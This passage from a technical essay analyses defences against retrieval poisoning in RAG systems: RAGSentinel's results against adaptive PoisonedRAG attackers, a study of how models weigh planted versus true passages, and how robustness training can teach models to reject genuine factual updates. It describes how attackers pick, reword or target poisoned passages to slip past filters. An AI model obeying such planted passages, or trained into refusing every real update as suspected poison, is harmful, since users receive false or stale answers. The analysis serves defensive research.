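| 4 | 44% | 36% |

Honest passages were still the majority in the last row, but the guarantee also requires a clear separation between poisoned and honest passages, which was presumably missing on many questions. In one published example, about the age for withdrawing money from a retirement account, two honest passages scored farther from the consensus than one of the planted passages.

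In the adaptive test, the attacker had 50 versions of each PoisonedRAG passage and could pick the one closest to the consensus point, the one with the longest vector that the software wouldn't shorten, or the one with the least effect on the chosen dimensions. The attack success rate was between 3% and 11%, compared with 4% to 9% for ordinary PoisonedRAG passages with Mistral 7B as the generator.

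This test was harder than its description suggests in one respect, because the attacker supposedly didn't know which encoder the defense used but simulated it with BGE-M3, the defense's default. It was otherwise easy, since the attacker didn't select passages by the combined score that decides whether the filter keeps them and never revised a passage after seeing the result. Quan and colleagues call an attacker who can query the encoder an open problem. Kumar and Sahaym got nearly all of their reworded documents past a detector they could query, which suggests that this problem is serious.

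RAGSentinel also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. With Mistral 7B, it fell by at most 5 points.

### How much to trust the model's memory

A 2024 experiment by Su and colleagues comes close to the two-passage case. They wrote false passages with PoisonedRAG's prompt and made true ones, which they call guiding passages, by putting the correct answer into the same prompt, so the two kinds were alike in form. The model chose between the correct answer, the planted answer and "I don't know". A neutral prompt instructed it to answer from the passages, and a skeptical one also let it declare the passages misleading and answer from its own judgment.

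The F1 score in this study combines accuracy on the questions that the model answered with accuracy on all questions. These are the scores for Natural Questions with a single passage in the prompt:

| Model | No passage | False passage, neutral | False passage, skeptical | True passage, neutral | True passage, skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 35.5 | 79.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
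| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 59.8 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 37.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

They then varied the numbers of false and true passages from 0 to 5 each. Scores fell as they added false passages and recovered as they added true ones, and the true passages helped most when there were many false ones. Ordinary passages from the corpus helped much less, and adding more of them beside one false passage hardly changed the scores. The study shows the full grid as colored dots without numerical values, so it gives no exact score for equal numbers of true and false passages.

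These models are now old, but the test's design still matters. When the true and false passages are alike and equal in number, little besides the model's memory can favor the true answer. These models already knew most of the answers, as the first column of scores shows. Distrusting the passages therefore appears to reduce accuracy very little, because the test contains few questions on which the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong.

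Suppose that in a share $u$ of conflicts between memory and passage, the memory is out of date and the passage is right, and that in a share $p$, the passage is poisoned and the memory is right. (Conflicts in which both are wrong don't affect the choice.) Trusting memory gives the right answer in a share $p$ of conflicts, and trusting the passage does so in a share $u$, so trusting memory is more accurate only when $p$ exceeds $u$.

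Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system meets 520 conflicts between its memory and retrieved passages in a week. In 500 of them the fact has really changed, and in 20 an attacker planted the passage. Then $u$, the share of real changes, is about 96%, and $p$, the share of planted passages, is about 4%. Always trusting memory produces 500 wrong answers, while always trusting the passages produces 20.

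But an attacker chooses which questions to poison. If the attacker targets the question of who runs OpenAI while Altman still has the job, $p$ for that question is close to 1, and the weekly average barely moves. A developer who sets the policy by that average will trust the false passage.

A more careful policy would trust memory on facts that rarely change, such as the location of Everest, and trust passages on facts that change often. Suppose that the slow-changing facts account for 5 of the real changes and 15 of the planted passages, and the fast-changing facts for the other 495 and 5. If the attackers learn of the policy and move all their passages to fast-changing facts, the numbers of wrong answers are:

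| Policy | Before the attackers move | After the attackers move |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust memory | 500 | 500 |
| Always trust the passage | 20 | 20 |
| Memory for slow-changing facts, passages for the rest | 10 | 25 |

The mixed policy halves the errors against static attackers but does slightly worse than trusting every passage against adaptive ones. It may still be useful, because an attacker who wants to lie about a particular slow-changing fact can't switch to another question. They would have to make the fact look as if it has changed, as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG do.

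### What this means for training labels

None of RAAT, ATM and RbFT adds training passages reporting a real change that makes the dataset's answer obsolete. Their training data therefore cover only cases where that answer is still correct.

Consider conflicts that the model can't tell apart, and let $w$ be the share of them in which the training target is the answer that the model already holds. If the model gives that answer with probability $a$ and the new one otherwise, its average loss is

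$$-w \log a - (1-w) \log(1-a),$$

which is smallest when $a = w$. Training on such conflicts teaches the model how often each answer was right in the training data, and nothing about which one is right now. If the labels always reject the conflicting passage, $w$ is 1, and the model learns to refuse every genuine update that looks like poison.

Adding a few genuine updates doesn't fix this. With $w = 0.8$, the model still assigns the old answer a higher probability, so a system that always outputs the most probable answer will keep rejecting every update. It accepts them only when $w$ falls below one half, the same threshold as in the choice between memory and passage, and then it accepts the matching poison too.

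The usual evaluations can't detect the problem because their clean questions come from the same dataset as the training questions and have the same kind of label. Kanaan and colleagues did test their assistants on genuine requests, and the losses on Gemma show that learned caution can make a model worse at handling them.

Developers could do better by giving the model information that differs between true and false passages, such as the publisher and date recorded by the retrieval software, and by including both true and false updates in training. Where nothing visible differs, a sensible reply reports the disagreement and names both sources, since the user may have information the system lacks. But an attacker could then cast doubt on an established fact with one well-written passage.

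A test of whether the training worked would also need both real and false reports of change. Researchers could collect facts that changed after the model's training and pair the old reports with the new ones. For facts that stayed the same, they could write equally convincing false reports of change. They could then publish the error rates on the two sets separately.
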